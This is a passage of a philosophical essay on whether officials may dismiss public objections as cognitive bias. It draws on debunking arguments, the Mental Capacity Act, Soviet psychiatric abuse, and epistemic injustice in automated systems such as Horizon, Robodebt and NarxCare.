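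Finally, 100 objectors see the questionnaire results, visit the hospital and talk to the interviewers in private. Seventy say they had been judging by familiarity and withdraw their objections, and they say the same a month later. The office can now attribute those 70 objections to status quo bias with some confidence. Its case is weaker for the other 30, who may have the same bias without seeing it, or may have a reason that nobody has asked about in the right way.

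### A protest that bias does not explain

In another town, the petition is just as long and the office again suspects bias. Here 50 per cent of residents choose the clinic when it is unnamed, and 60 per cent do when they read that it already exists. The bias is real, but it raises support by only 10 percentage points, while 80 per cent of the town opposes the closure.

Opposition is 95 per cent among people without cars and 65 per cent among people with them. Many of those without cars explain that the last bus home leaves the hospital at half past five. A general attachment to existing arrangements would not produce this difference.

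The office does badly under scrutiny. Its forecast assumed that everyone would drive at midday. When the reviewer shows the planners two studies with identical methods, they find more faults in the one that counts against closures.

Residents would welcome longer opening hours at the clinic, so they oppose change in only one direction, and the reversal test gives no reason to suspect bias. When the interviewers show them the questionnaire results, several agree that familiarity may influence their view. Hardly anyone withdraws the objection, and most cite the bus timetable.

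If the office had stopped after the questionnaire, it could have truthfully said that it had found status quo bias in the town, but it would have been wrong about why people were protesting. It needs to rerun its forecast with the real bus times before it says anything more about residents' psychology.

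## What a justified attribution of bias permits

In the town with the frequent free bus, 70 objectors recognised their own status quo bias and withdrew. Thousands of others signed the same petition and never met the interviewers. Suppose they still object, and suppose the planning office is right that the same bias explains why. An office that wanted to ignore them could argue like this:

1. A bias causes the objection.
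2. The bias would cause the same objection whether the closure was good or bad.
3. So the objection is no evidence that the closure is bad.
4. So the office may ignore the objection.

The office needs evidence for the two premises, and the five tests are one way to get it. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises show only that the fact that these people object is, by itself, uninformative. The objectors' reasons may still be good, and the office may owe them more than an accurate estimate of how good the closure is.

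### What a bad origin can show

Some writers have suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, uses this suggestion to illustrate the genetic fallacy. Even if it is true, refuting Marx still requires finding flaws in the reasons he gave.

A better way to argue from a belief's origin is what philosophers call debunking. If someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin, the belief is unjustified, and she should drop it once she realises how she got it. Kahane calls a process "off track" if it does not follow the truth, and a person is not justified in holding a belief that such a process explains. The first three lines of the office's argument have roughly this form.

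Whether such an explanation is true is a separate question from what it would show if true. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives the example of Sigmund Freud's theory that belief in God grew out of repressed guilt over a prehistoric crime. Few scientists take the theory seriously now, but Freud was right that it would damage religious belief if it were correct.

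The explanation also has to be very complete, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with the truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Kahane therefore requires that the off-track process explain the belief without help from any process that tracks the truth. Suppose a woman's attachment to the clinic makes her compare the two sites, and she discovers that the hospital has no Punjabi interpreter. If that discovery now sustains her objection, bias does not explain why she still objects, even though it led her to make the comparison.

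A successful debunking removes support for a belief without showing that the belief is false, so the office should be no surer of its plan than it was before the protest. If the planners favour the closure mainly because their director does, their belief is debunked too, and both sides have to go back to the evidence.

The reasons that biased people give still need an answer. Kahane distinguishes between whether a person's belief is justified and whether it could be justified, perhaps by reasons she has already given. That distinction matters here because the office is deciding whether to close a clinic, not judging how well residents reason. If a man who dislikes all change complains that the hospital's ramp is too steep for a wheelchair, someone can still check his claim by measuring the ramp.

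Debunking is strongest when someone has no further reasons to give. Judgements of value eventually rest on intuition, and if a bias explains the intuition, there may be nothing else to support the judgement. A resident who insists that a town ought to have its own doctor, and can add nothing more, may be in this position. However, Kahane argues that debunking a value in this way presupposes a truth about value that does not depend on people's attitudes, since without one there is nothing for a biased process to get wrong. If the clinic matters partly because residents care about it, they can hardly be mistaken about that part of its value. So the office can debunk a belief about ambulance times much more easily than a wish to keep a doctor nearby.

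### Votes, refusals and demands for reasons

The last line of the office's argument assumes that an objection is only evidence, but an owner's refusal is a counterexample. The political philosopher David Estlund points out in *Democratic Authority* (2007) that if he refuses to lend you his car, you may not use it, even if he is wrong to refuse. Proving that loss aversion caused his refusal would not give you permission.

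Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone who knows best has the right to rule. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from expertise. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Expertise could be that basis only if people with a wide range of reasonable views, including many who are mistaken, could accept the claim to expertise.

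He applies this to economists in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006). Even if economists know best, other citizens can reasonably worry that some unnoticed trait that goes with higher education distorts economists' judgement. If being right were enough to justify ruling, the truth of Catholicism would entitle Catholics to rule everyone else. By the same reasoning, being right about the closure and the residents' bias doesn't entitle a planning office to decide. It might be entitled to decide because an elected council gave it the job and residents had a say.

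The effect of a proven bias therefore depends on what the objector is doing.

| What the objector is doing | Normal effect of the objection | What a proven bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting that the decision seems bad | Lowers confidence in the decision | Removes some or all of that effect |
| Giving a reason | Calls for an answer to the reason | Nothing, since the reason may still be good |
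| Voting | Adds one vote | Nothing |
| Refusing the use of their body or property | Forbids it | Nothing, unless they are unable to decide |
| Demanding a justification | Calls for an explanation | Nothing, though it may affect which explanation helps |

Protesters often do several of these things at once, but none of them entitles protesters to get their way. Estlund rejects an individual veto over democratic decisions because it would favour existing arrangements whether or not they were just. He also thinks that a wrongful refusal to accept someone's authority can be void. For example, if you owe a friend help with cleaning his garage, you can't escape the obligation by refusing to take his instructions.

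In another of his examples, a taxpayer's objections are heard in public debate but answered poorly, and the tax is unjust. The taxpayer still has to pay, because the law came from a procedure that tends to reach good decisions. Residents could likewise be wrongly overruled and still be bound by the decision. But if the office had discarded their letters because of what caused them, it would have left out the hearing and the answers, which help give such a procedure its authority.

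Estlund does dismiss some objections as "morally weightless", namely those that depend on certain points of view, such as the belief that one race should rule another. He does not give a complete list of these views, so others could be added. But status quo bias is so common that disqualifying everyone who has it would leave few people to whom the office had to justify anything, and would probably disqualify the planners too.

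People may also object to how the office treats them, even if its decision is good for them. In a 2014 article in The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raises this worry about nudges in terms of dignity, by which he means a person's awareness of her own worth as a chooser. A pension default uses a worker's inertia to produce a good result but leaves her no better at thinking about pensions. Waldron accepts that many individual nudges are sensible and admits that he chooses badly himself, but he wishes he "could be made a better chooser".

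In *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism*, a reply published on In Due Course, the philosopher Joseph Heath describes this as exactly the view people need to abandon. His book *Enlightenment 2.0* argues that people reason well only with help from their surroundings. That is a good reason to rearrange a cafeteria, where hardly anyone wants a long discussion about cake, but a poor reason to ignore a protest, because the office can help residents reason by answering them.

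### The case for overriding biased choices

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a reason to treat biased choices differently. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought that the criminal law should never stop competent adults from voluntarily harming only themselves, but that it may stop them if the choice is not voluntary enough. He described nonvoluntary choices as "the genuine choices of no one at all". Coercion, factual mistakes, strong emotion, careless thinking and errors of reasoning all make a choice less voluntary. The more serious and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be.

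Feinberg's rule concerns people who are about to harm themselves, so an official cannot use it to claim that overriding a biased protest overrides nobody. Residents who march to keep a clinic are opposing something that the office plans to do to them. Nor could the office use the rule to appeal to their future gratitude. On Feinberg's view, as Arneson reads it, a young person's voluntary decision to smoke stands even if older people usually regret having decided to smoke.

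Feinberg also allowed temporary intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary, in a passage that Arneson quotes in his earlier *Mill versus Paternalism*. A planning office that suspects bias could similarly postpone the closure while it talks to the objectors.

Arneson considers Feinberg too strict. He would sometimes override even a fully voluntary choice, if the person stood to gain a great deal and the interference was slight, and he calls it fanaticism to rule this out absolutely. On this view, the office hardly needs to prove bias, but it has to compare what residents would gain from the closure with what they would lose by being overruled, which it fails to do if it just dismisses their objections.

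Other people may also suffer from a group's bad judgement. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, imagines three juries. One ignores the trial, another relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. None of these verdicts has authority, even if it happens to be correct. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to have incompetent or unreasonable decision-makers, including voters, force high-stakes decisions on them. He suggests requiring people to pass an exam before they can vote.

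Brennan thinks he avoids the expert/boss fallacy because he claims only that incompetent people should not rule, not that experts should. He concedes that reasonable people would disagree about any test of competence, which makes a restricted vote unjust too, though he thinks it is less unjust than letting everybody vote. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* defends the universal vote by arguing that restricting it cannot guarantee a competent decision.

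Brennan's argument does count against giving the town a veto. If the clinic uses money that would prevent stroke deaths elsewhere in the district, a veto would let the town's bias harm people there. But people who object without a veto do not rule anyone, so they should be heard even if they are biased, just as a jury must listen to an irrational defendant's case.

The argument also applies to the office, because Brennan includes bureaucrats among those who must be competent. He requires them to make each decision competently, however good their general record. Officials who threw out two thousand letters because of a label, without checking the reasons in them, would be acting like the jury that ignored the trial.

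### A law for overriding people

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* is a working example of a rule for overriding people. It sets the conditions under which people in England and Wales can lose the power to make a decision about their own lives because of a fault in how they decide. According to the government's explanatory notes, everyone is presumed to have capacity until someone proves otherwise. Before treating someone as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them. An unwise decision does not by itself disprove capacity, and people with capacity may make "irrational or eccentric decisions".

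To show that a person lacks capacity, an assessor must establish that the person cannot understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, use and weigh it, or communicate a choice. The assessor must also establish that this inability comes from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, such as dementia or brain damage. The assessor has to present the information in a way that suits the person and may not rely on assumptions about age, appearance or disability. The finding covers only one matter at one time, so a woman who cannot decide whether to sell her house may still be able to decide who visits her.

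Status quo bias would not come close to meeting these conditions, because it is a common tendency in healthy people rather than an impairment. A resident who understands the closure, thinks it over and gives too much weight to a familiar building has at worst made an unwise decision.

Even a finding of incapacity does not permit others to dismiss a person's objections. Whoever decides for the person must act in the person's best interests and involve them as far as possible. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and look for a less restrictive option. If the person may recover capacity, the decision-maker should ask whether the decision can wait. The person's wishes do not automatically prevail, because best interests is an objective test. Even so, a patient in a state of toxic confusion has more say under the Act than a healthy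 resident with an ordinary bias would have if the argument for dismissal were accepted.

The law has recently changed on deprivation of liberty, which is related to capacity but is a separate question. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to the definition of deprivation of liberty* (2026) followed a Supreme Court judgment of 2 June on when care arrangements amount to a deprivation of liberty. The change affects which people get extra legal safeguards, and the International Bar Association's *Rule of law* reports that disability charities reacted with alarm.

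The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which interprets the UN disability convention, makes a more basic criticism. In its *General comment No. 1* (2014), it separates mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions, from legal capacity, the right to make decisions that the law recognises. It argues that a lack of skill never justifies taking away the right, whether the evidence is a diagnosis, the bad results of a choice, or a test of whether someone can understand and weigh information. The committee objects that officials apply such tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the tests presume people can accurately assess the inner workings of the mind.

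The committee wants states to support people in making their own decisions and respect their right to take risks and make mistakes. If nobody can find out what a person wants, even after significant efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests. This is a kind of preference inference, which the committee allows only as a last resort.

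The committee is right that it is hard to know what someone thinks, and an office that has only survey averages knows less about any one resident than a doctor knows about a patient after talking to him for an hour. The committee's remedy is harder to apply to a delirious man who has wanted to live all his life but pulls out his drip, because someone still has to judge which of his wishes to follow.

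Much of the Act's procedure can also be applied to public protest. An office can presume that objectors are competent, put the burden of proof on whoever alleges a bias, and give people clear information before it judges them. It can limit any finding of bias to the dispute at hand and refuse to count disagreement with its plan as evidence of bias. If it does find a bias, it can still ask what the objectors want and choose the plan that takes the least from them.

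A capable patient's refusal of an operation settles the matter because it is her body, but a town's refusal of a closure does not, because other people who share the budget also have claims. The Act also deals with one person at a time, whereas an office may be tempted to assume that its finding about the 70 objectors who withdrew applies to everyone else who signed the petition.

### A diagnosis in place of an answer

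In August 1968 the poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya joined a small demonstration in Moscow's Red Square against the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. The authorities arrested her the following year. Psychiatrists diagnosed her with "sluggish schizophrenia", and the state confined her until 1972, partly in a psychiatric hospital. After she emigrated to France, psychiatrists there found her mentally normal.

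Andrei Snezhnevsky, who led the dominant school of psychiatry in Moscow, developed the diagnosis. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* describes it as a slowly developing form of schizophrenia without the usual symptoms of psychosis. Psychiatrists often based it only on indirect signs and minor changes of personality. While Western psychiatrists were restricting schizophrenia to its most severe forms, Snezhnevsky's school defined it so broadly that psychiatrists could declare critics of the political system legally incompetent.

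The category had roots in psychiatric research and was not simply a police invention. *"Early Psychosis" as a mirror of biologist controversies* traces Soviet research on mild schizophrenia back to 1924, and Schacht (2023), in *„Was uns Schizophrenie heisst …“*, places the category's origins in an international network of experts from which Soviet psychiatry later became isolated. A concept with a respectable history can therefore be used to dismiss objections if it is vague enough and outsiders cannot check how psychiatrists apply it.

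There is no exact count of the victims. Van Voren (2021) writes in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* that the small group of psychiatrists who dominated Soviet psychiatry caused the forced hospitalisation of thousands of dissenters, and that sluggish schizophrenia was the main diagnosis used against them. *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* (2016) cites extensive reports of systematic abuse in Romania, but only isolated cases in Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria. Researchers found no systematic abuse in East Germany, although politics and psychiatry were closely connected there.

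The Soviet procedure went almost directly from the first line of the argument for dismissal to the last. Officials asserted that an illness caused the protest, often with little evidence apart from the dissent itself. They skipped the second premise, that the illness would have produced the same protest whatever the government did, even though Gorbanevskaya had demonstrated in response to a particular invasion. They also skipped the question of evidence, because once they had a diagnosis they did not have to discuss whether the invasion was justified, which even a correct diagnosis would not have settled.

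The procedure also did the opposite of what the safeguards in the Mental Capacity Act require. Psychiatrists treated an unwelcome opinion as a sign of incapacity, and declaring someone legally incompetent took away their control over much more than a single decision. A planning office that blames a protest on bias does not lock anyone up, and its evidence may be much better, but it too could use the label instead of answering the objection.

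Dissidents exposed the practice by showing outsiders the psychiatrists' reasoning. In 1971 Vladimir Bukovsky, who had been held in Soviet psychiatric hospitals, sent Western psychiatrists about 150 pages of documents, including official reports on several dissidents. The Soviet authorities imprisoned him. The World Psychiatric Association took no action that year, but in 1977 it narrowly voted to condemn the abuse. According to *Ending political abuse of psychiatry*, the Soviet Union withdrew from the association in 1983 and returned six years later, subject to conditions. In April 2021 the association congratulated one of the main researchers on sluggish schizophrenia on his 90th birthday, which prompted van Voren to write his article.

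## Epistemic injustice when automated systems discount complaints

Once Soviet psychiatrists had diagnosed a dissident, officials could discount whatever the dissident said. Philosophers class this as an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower, such as giving their word too little credit because of prejudice. Computers can contribute to the same kind of wrong without anyone intending it. Inquiries in several countries have examined what happened to people who told officials that a computer was mistaken.

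### Being disbelieved and being unable to explain

The British philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, which describes two forms. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Fricker's example comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, but the fiancé's father attributes her suspicion to female intuition, so he trusts Ripley instead and never properly considers her evidence.

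Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot understand or explain an important experience because their society lacks the concepts for it. This gap exists partly because people like them have had little say in forming the society's concepts. In Fricker's example, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a senior colleague repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to say why she had left. She had no name for what had happened, so she cited personal reasons, and officials refused her claim. Milano and Prunkl recount in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* how she came to understand her experience by talking to Lin Farley, who had discussed unwanted advances with students in her seminar. Those discussions led to the term "sexual harassment".

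For Fricker, testimonial injustice occurs only when a hearer underrates a speaker because of identity prejudice, meaning prejudice against a social group such as women or an ethnic minority. This condition, which matters for computers, excludes honest mistakes. If someone wrongly takes a shy man's lowered eyes as a sign of lying, the man is unlucky, but on Fricker's account he has not suffered a testimonial injustice.

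### A low score for rationality

A preference-inference model can reduce a person's credibility by assigning them a low value of the rationality parameter β. Suppose the planning office wants to know whether residents prefer the clinic or the hospital, and assumes that whichever they prefer is worth 1 more to them. Under the softmax rule, one resident's statement that she prefers the clinic multiplies the odds in its favour by e^β. This factor is about 7.4 when β is 2 but only about 1.2 when β is 0.2, so it takes ten independent residents with the lower value saying the same thing to count as much as one with the higher value.

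Now suppose the office estimated each person's β from how consistently they answered a long questionnaire in English. Residents who speak mainly Punjabi misread some questions and got low values. They know as well as anyone whether they want the clinic, so they have a large credibility deficit.

This meets Fricker's condition if the staff never checked the result because they expected immigrants to be muddled, but not if the office made an honest mistake about the questionnaire. Fricker thinks of prejudice as a judgement that resists evidence, so even an honest mistake becomes harder to call innocent if residents point out the language problem and the office keeps the scores anyway. If a low β is accurate for the kind of statement in question, there is no deficit, because the person gets the credibility they deserve.

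Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, apply the idea more widely, arguing that anyone in a subordinate position can suffer this kind of injustice, from a prisoner who cannot challenge an automated parole decision to a university lecturer. They also argue that people can be harmed as knowers even when they benefit in other ways, as when someone helps them in the mistaken belief that they cannot help themselves. On this view, residents could have grounds to complain about how the office treated their word even if the closure improved their health. Symons and Alvarado add that such harms are not always unjust.

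### A score between doctor and patient

American doctors and pharmacists use a program called NarxCare to judge how likely a patient is to misuse opioids or overdose. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer et al., 2026) reports that more than 20 states have built it into their prescription databases. Bamboo Health, the company behind it, published a technical description in 2023. The score comes from a fairly simple statistical model whose inputs include the size of a patient's doses and the number of doctors and pharmacies involved.

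Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, discusses a patient, Kathryn, whose story the journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in *Wired*. Kathryn took opioids for severe pain from endometriosis. During a hospital stay, staff stopped treating her pain and discharged her, and her gynaecologist then stopped seeing her as a patient. She learned only later that she had a high risk score. According to Szalavitz, the score was probably high because the database listed drugs prescribed for Kathryn's dogs under Kathryn's name. Kathryn could have explained this quickly if anyone had shown her the record and believed her.

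Some signs of risk have innocent explanations. A patient with a complicated illness sees more specialists, and Pozzi adds that people in rural areas travel further for their medicine. When such a patient says she is in pain and does not misuse her drugs, the score gives her doctor a reason to doubt both statements. *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, Pozzi's dissertation (2024), treats this as testimonial injustice because the doctor believes the score over the patient by default. Her earlier article argues that it is also hermeneutical injustice, because the program in effect determines what "high risk" means and neither doctor nor patient can examine how.

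Bamboo Health says that doctors should not refuse treatment based on the score alone. But Pozzi points out that a doctor who prescribes opioids to a flagged patient risks being labelled an overprescriber and could lose their licence. A doctor may therefore follow the score while privately believing the patient.

Nobody has a reliable count of the patients the program has wrongly flagged. Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the model from its published description, using Californian prescription records and national insurance claims. They measured precision, the share of flagged patients who had the problem. Bamboo Health had reported a precision of 0.75, but the rebuilt models scored between 0.01 and 0.32. Even at 0.32, about two in three flagged patients would not have the problem.

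These figures show that outsiders cannot confirm the accuracy of a score that affects whether doctors believe their patients. They don't show that NarxCare itself is that inaccurate, because Bamboo Health trained its model on overdose deaths, while Wang and colleagues had to predict treatment for addiction or diagnoses of opioid-related harm. The company may also use unpublished steps.

### Believing Horizon over the postmasters

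In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the company now called Fujitsu, in its branches. Bugs sometimes made it show shortfalls that did not exist. Postmasters, who ran most branches under contract, were liable for shortfalls. The Post Office demanded that they pay, suspended thousands of them and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on evidence that included Horizon data. At the time of its report, about 10,000 people were eligible for redress. Families attributed 13 suicides to the false shortfalls, a connection the Inquiry considers a real possibility but could not establish. At least 59 other people said they had considered suicide.

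Postmasters began to complain about false data almost as soon as Horizon was introduced. The Inquiry finds that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the system could produce such errors, yet the organisation kept insisting that the data were accurate. Many callers to its helpdesk were left believing nobody else had the problem. The family of Martin Griffiths, who took his own life in 2013, say he was made to feel he was the only one. His sister told him that other postmasters were also complaining, but by then he was too depressed to respond.

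Jacqueline McDonald's branch in Oxfordshire called the helpdesk 256 times about transactions and balancing in the period before the audit that led to her suspension. She pleaded guilty to false accounting and later, on her barrister's advice, to theft, in the hope of a shorter sentence. She received 18 months in prison, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. Her case also shows how disbelief can produce evidence that seems to justify it, since anyone who took convictions as a sign that Horizon was reliable would have counted her guilty plea in its favour.

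*Analyzing Epistemic Injustice*, by the computer scientist Joris Hulstijn with Dong and Markovich, describes a pattern of reasoning that fits the Post Office well. The people responsible for a system start from the belief that it cannot be wrong. They infer that a complaint about it must be mistaken, and that a person who persists is probably lying for gain. They first doubt what the person says, then doubt the person. Hulstijn and colleagues call the first step content-based injustice, and it doesn't require any prejudice against a social group.

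Prejudice may have made things worse for some postmasters. A document for Post Office investigators that came to light in 2023 classified suspects by race in offensive terms. But the organisation disbelieved postmasters of every background, so Fricker's condition does not cover most of what happened. Symons and Alvarado's wider account fits better, because all the postmasters were in a subordinate position.

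Courts began to overturn convictions based on Horizon after a group of about 555 claimants won two judgments against the Post Office in 2019. Parliament quashed many of the rest by statute in 2024. By October 2025, officials had assessed 1,002 cases and identified 611 people whose convictions the law had quashed, according to the justice minister Alex Davies-Jones (2026, *Letter from the Minister for Victims*).

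By the end of July 2026, the government and the Post Office had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). That averages about £125,000 each, but claimants' losses ranged from small sums to homes, businesses and years in prison. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the claims process as slow and adversarial. A separate review covers about 100 postmasters whom the benefits department prosecuted with the Post Office's help. It was still behind schedule in July, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

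### The presumption that computers work

The law of England and Wales made postmasters' position harder. Under a 1984 act, anyone who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping this rule, and the Post Office supported the change. Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* describes a 1995 letter in which the Post Office said that prosecutions would be difficult unless courts presumed such evidence to be accurate. Computer Weekly quotes the Post Office as calling the old rule "somewhat onerous".

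Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise, as New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025) explains. A postmaster could in theory rebut the presumption, but the evidence she needed was in the records of Fujitsu and the Post Office.

The presumption also confuses how reliable a system is overall with how reliable it is when it reports a shortfall. Suppose a system gets a branch's daily accounts right 99.99 per cent of the time. With 10,000 branches open 300 days a year, it still produces 300 wrong accounts a year. If half of those errors show money missing, and dishonest staff cause another 100 shortfalls, computer errors account for 150 of the 250 reported shortfalls. Any given shortfall is then more likely to be a computer error than the result of dishonesty, even though the system is almost always right.

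The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the legal presumption on computer evidence in January 2025. In its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the ministry said that the Horizon scandal had shown the presumption to be flawed. Peers later proposed an amendment in the House of Lords. Minister Lord Stockwood replied that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. The presumption apparently remains in force in 2026.

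Probable Futures, a group of academics, has proposed that prosecutors should have to prove that their software is reliable, with closer scrutiny for more complex systems. That would have helped postmasters who had no access to Fujitsu's records. However, DIGIT reported that the government blames the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that a new rule could not stop a party from misleading a court. This is true, but a party that has to prove reliability finds it harder to keep quiet about known bugs.

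### Debts that people could not dispute

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and reclaimed it if it suspected fraud or found problems with the paperwork. For years, under an all-or-nothing rule, parents who had failed to pay a small part of their childcare costs, or could not prove they had paid it, might have to return the whole year's allowance. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros.

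A risk model helped choose which applications officials would examine, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The case that identity prejudice was involved is much stronger here than with Horizon, although people made the decisions that followed.

Parents said they had paid and had sent in the documents. Officials often did not tell them what was missing or took many months to deal with an objection. Some parents who asked for their files got pages that were almost completely blacked out. Hulstijn and colleagues report that officials ignored complaints or rejected them without giving reasons. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the next month. By 2025 the state had recognised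 roughly 40,000 parents as victims, and its compensation scheme was still running.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, reclaimed welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. Suppose a woman had no work for the first half of a year and claimed benefits, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight in the second half. The scheme treated her yearly income of A$26,000 as A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight while on benefits.

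She then had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from a job she had left years before. Australia's ombudsman found in 2017 that the first letters had omitted the telephone number of the team that dealt with these cases. That year a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and because decisions at that level were unpublished, other people with the same problem did not hear of them. The scheme continued for more than two years after the ruling.

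The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, the most powerful kind of Australian public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel". By then the government had refunded the money it collected, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

*Epistemic Injustice and Government Information Systems* (Hulstijn, Dong and Markovich, 2024), a later paper on both scandals, classifies the failures as several types of epistemic injustice. One type is hermeneutical injustice, where a parent or a student on benefits may know that something is wrong but not know the legal terms to say so. The woman with the averaged income could say "I didn't earn that then", but the form might ask only about her annual income, which was correct.

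Milano and Prunkl identify a further obstacle, which they call epistemic fragmentation. People profiled by a website each see something different and do not know what others see, unlike people in a seminar room, who all hear the same talk and can discuss it. A woman who sees advertisements only for badly paid jobs has no reason to suspect that men see better ones. Milano and Prunkl write about online profiling, but welfare claimants who receive separate letters and postmasters who believe that no one else has a shortfall are isolated in much the same way. Carmita Wood, by contrast, found out what had happened to her because she met someone who had heard similar stories.

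NarxCare estimates a medical risk, Horizon kept accounts, the Dutch model selected applications and Robodebt averaged incomes. None of them inferred a cognitive bias, so these cases show how institutions treat people who contradict a trusted system, not how well bias models work or how often people misuse them. An institution with a bias model could also attribute such people's objections to bias, including their complaints about the model itself.

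### Machines that sort objections

Governments have also begun to use language models to analyze what the public sends them. The British government's AI team built a tool called Consult, which finds the common themes in responses to a consultation and labels each response with the themes it mentions. It does not assess whether a response is rational.

The Scottish Government first used Consult on more than 2,000 responses about the regulation of cosmetic procedures. Officials checked the results, and the published evaluation reported an F1 score of 0.76. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool assigns a wrong theme or misses a right one. The errors barely changed the ranking of themes by frequency. In 2025 a review of the water industry used Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

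An automated tool that sorts letters by theme could benefit objectors, because officials who cannot read 50,000 letters might otherwise sample or skim them. But the ranking of themes is a poor test of whether the tool has caught the most important objections. Suppose 1,400 of 2,000 residents write that they love the clinic, and three write that the hospital has no Punjabi interpreter. If the tool misses all three, the ranking hardly changes, but officials never learn the one fact they did not already know. A better test would be to plant a few rare, important points among the responses and count how many reach the officials.

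The risk would increase if an office asked a model to label each response as, for example, emotional or biased. *Testimonial Injustice in Governmental AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes three ways government AI can affect testimony: officials may use it to bypass what people say, to give it less weight, or to challenge its truth. Sorting responses by theme need not do any of these, but labelling a response as biased reduces its weight before anyone has read it.

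### People who never stop complaining

Some complaints do come from a disturbed state of mind. In *Unusually persistent complainants* (2004), the psychiatrist Grant Lester and three colleagues asked staff at Australian ombudsmen's offices about 52 unusually persistent complainants and compared this group with more ordinary complainants. The persistent complainants pursued their cases for longer, telephoned more often and sent far more material, often with heavy underlining and capital letters. They were also more likely to want personal vindication and revenge, which an ombudsman cannot provide. The researchers linked the most extreme cases to querulous paranoia, an old diagnosis for people whose pursuit of a grievance takes over their lives. Such people can lose their savings and families, and may need help that a complaints office cannot give.

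The study relied on complaint handlers' reports, so it describes how these people looked to the staff who had failed to satisfy them. Someone who was right, and whom officials had ignored for years, would show many of the same signs. A helpdesk that judged by the number of calls would have put Jacqueline McDonald's branch near the top of its list of difficult complainants. The postmasters' campaign group, founded in 2009, fought for a decade and certainly wanted vindication. A model trained on the files of "difficult" complainants would flag people who were right along with the rest, and could not distinguish between them.

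*Complaints against health professionals regarding patients' suicidal thoughts and behaviours*, a Dutch study of medical discipline, identified ten people who had each brought at least two cases. They made up 11 per cent of complainants but brought 29 per cent of complaints. The authorities upheld about 10 per cent of their complaints, compared with an average of 24 per cent. It would therefore be accurate to predict that a complaint from one of them is less likely to be upheld. But seven of their 74 complaints were justified, and a rule to ignore serial complainants would have missed those seven failings.

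Most people who complain are not like this. *Traumatic journeys; understanding the rhetoric of patients' complaints* found that only one writer in a set of complaint letters to the Scottish health service mentioned suing. The others wanted an investigation and an explanation, or answers to particular questions. The study also cites a survey in which 27 per cent of people had been unhappy with a public service in the past year, but only about a third of those had complained. For each complaint an office receives, there may be two more people who had a similar experience and did not complain.

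### Whether software can be prejudiced

One could object that this stretches Fricker's idea too far, because prejudice is an attitude and software has no attitudes. Fricker also thinks of the prejudiced hearer as someone who clings to a belief for emotional reasons, which software cannot do.

The objection is right about the software, but in each case people also decided what the output meant and how to treat those who disputed it. Dutch officials chose to include nationality in the risk model. A doctor who reads a high score may already half believe that patients who ask for opioids are addicts. If so, identity prejudice affects how the doctor hears the patient in the ordinary way, and the score makes the doctor's judgment look objective. Where nobody is prejudiced, as may be true of much of Robodebt, it seems more accurate to say that people suffered epistemic harm through negligence. They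 still had a serious grievance, and officials had the same duty to put it right.

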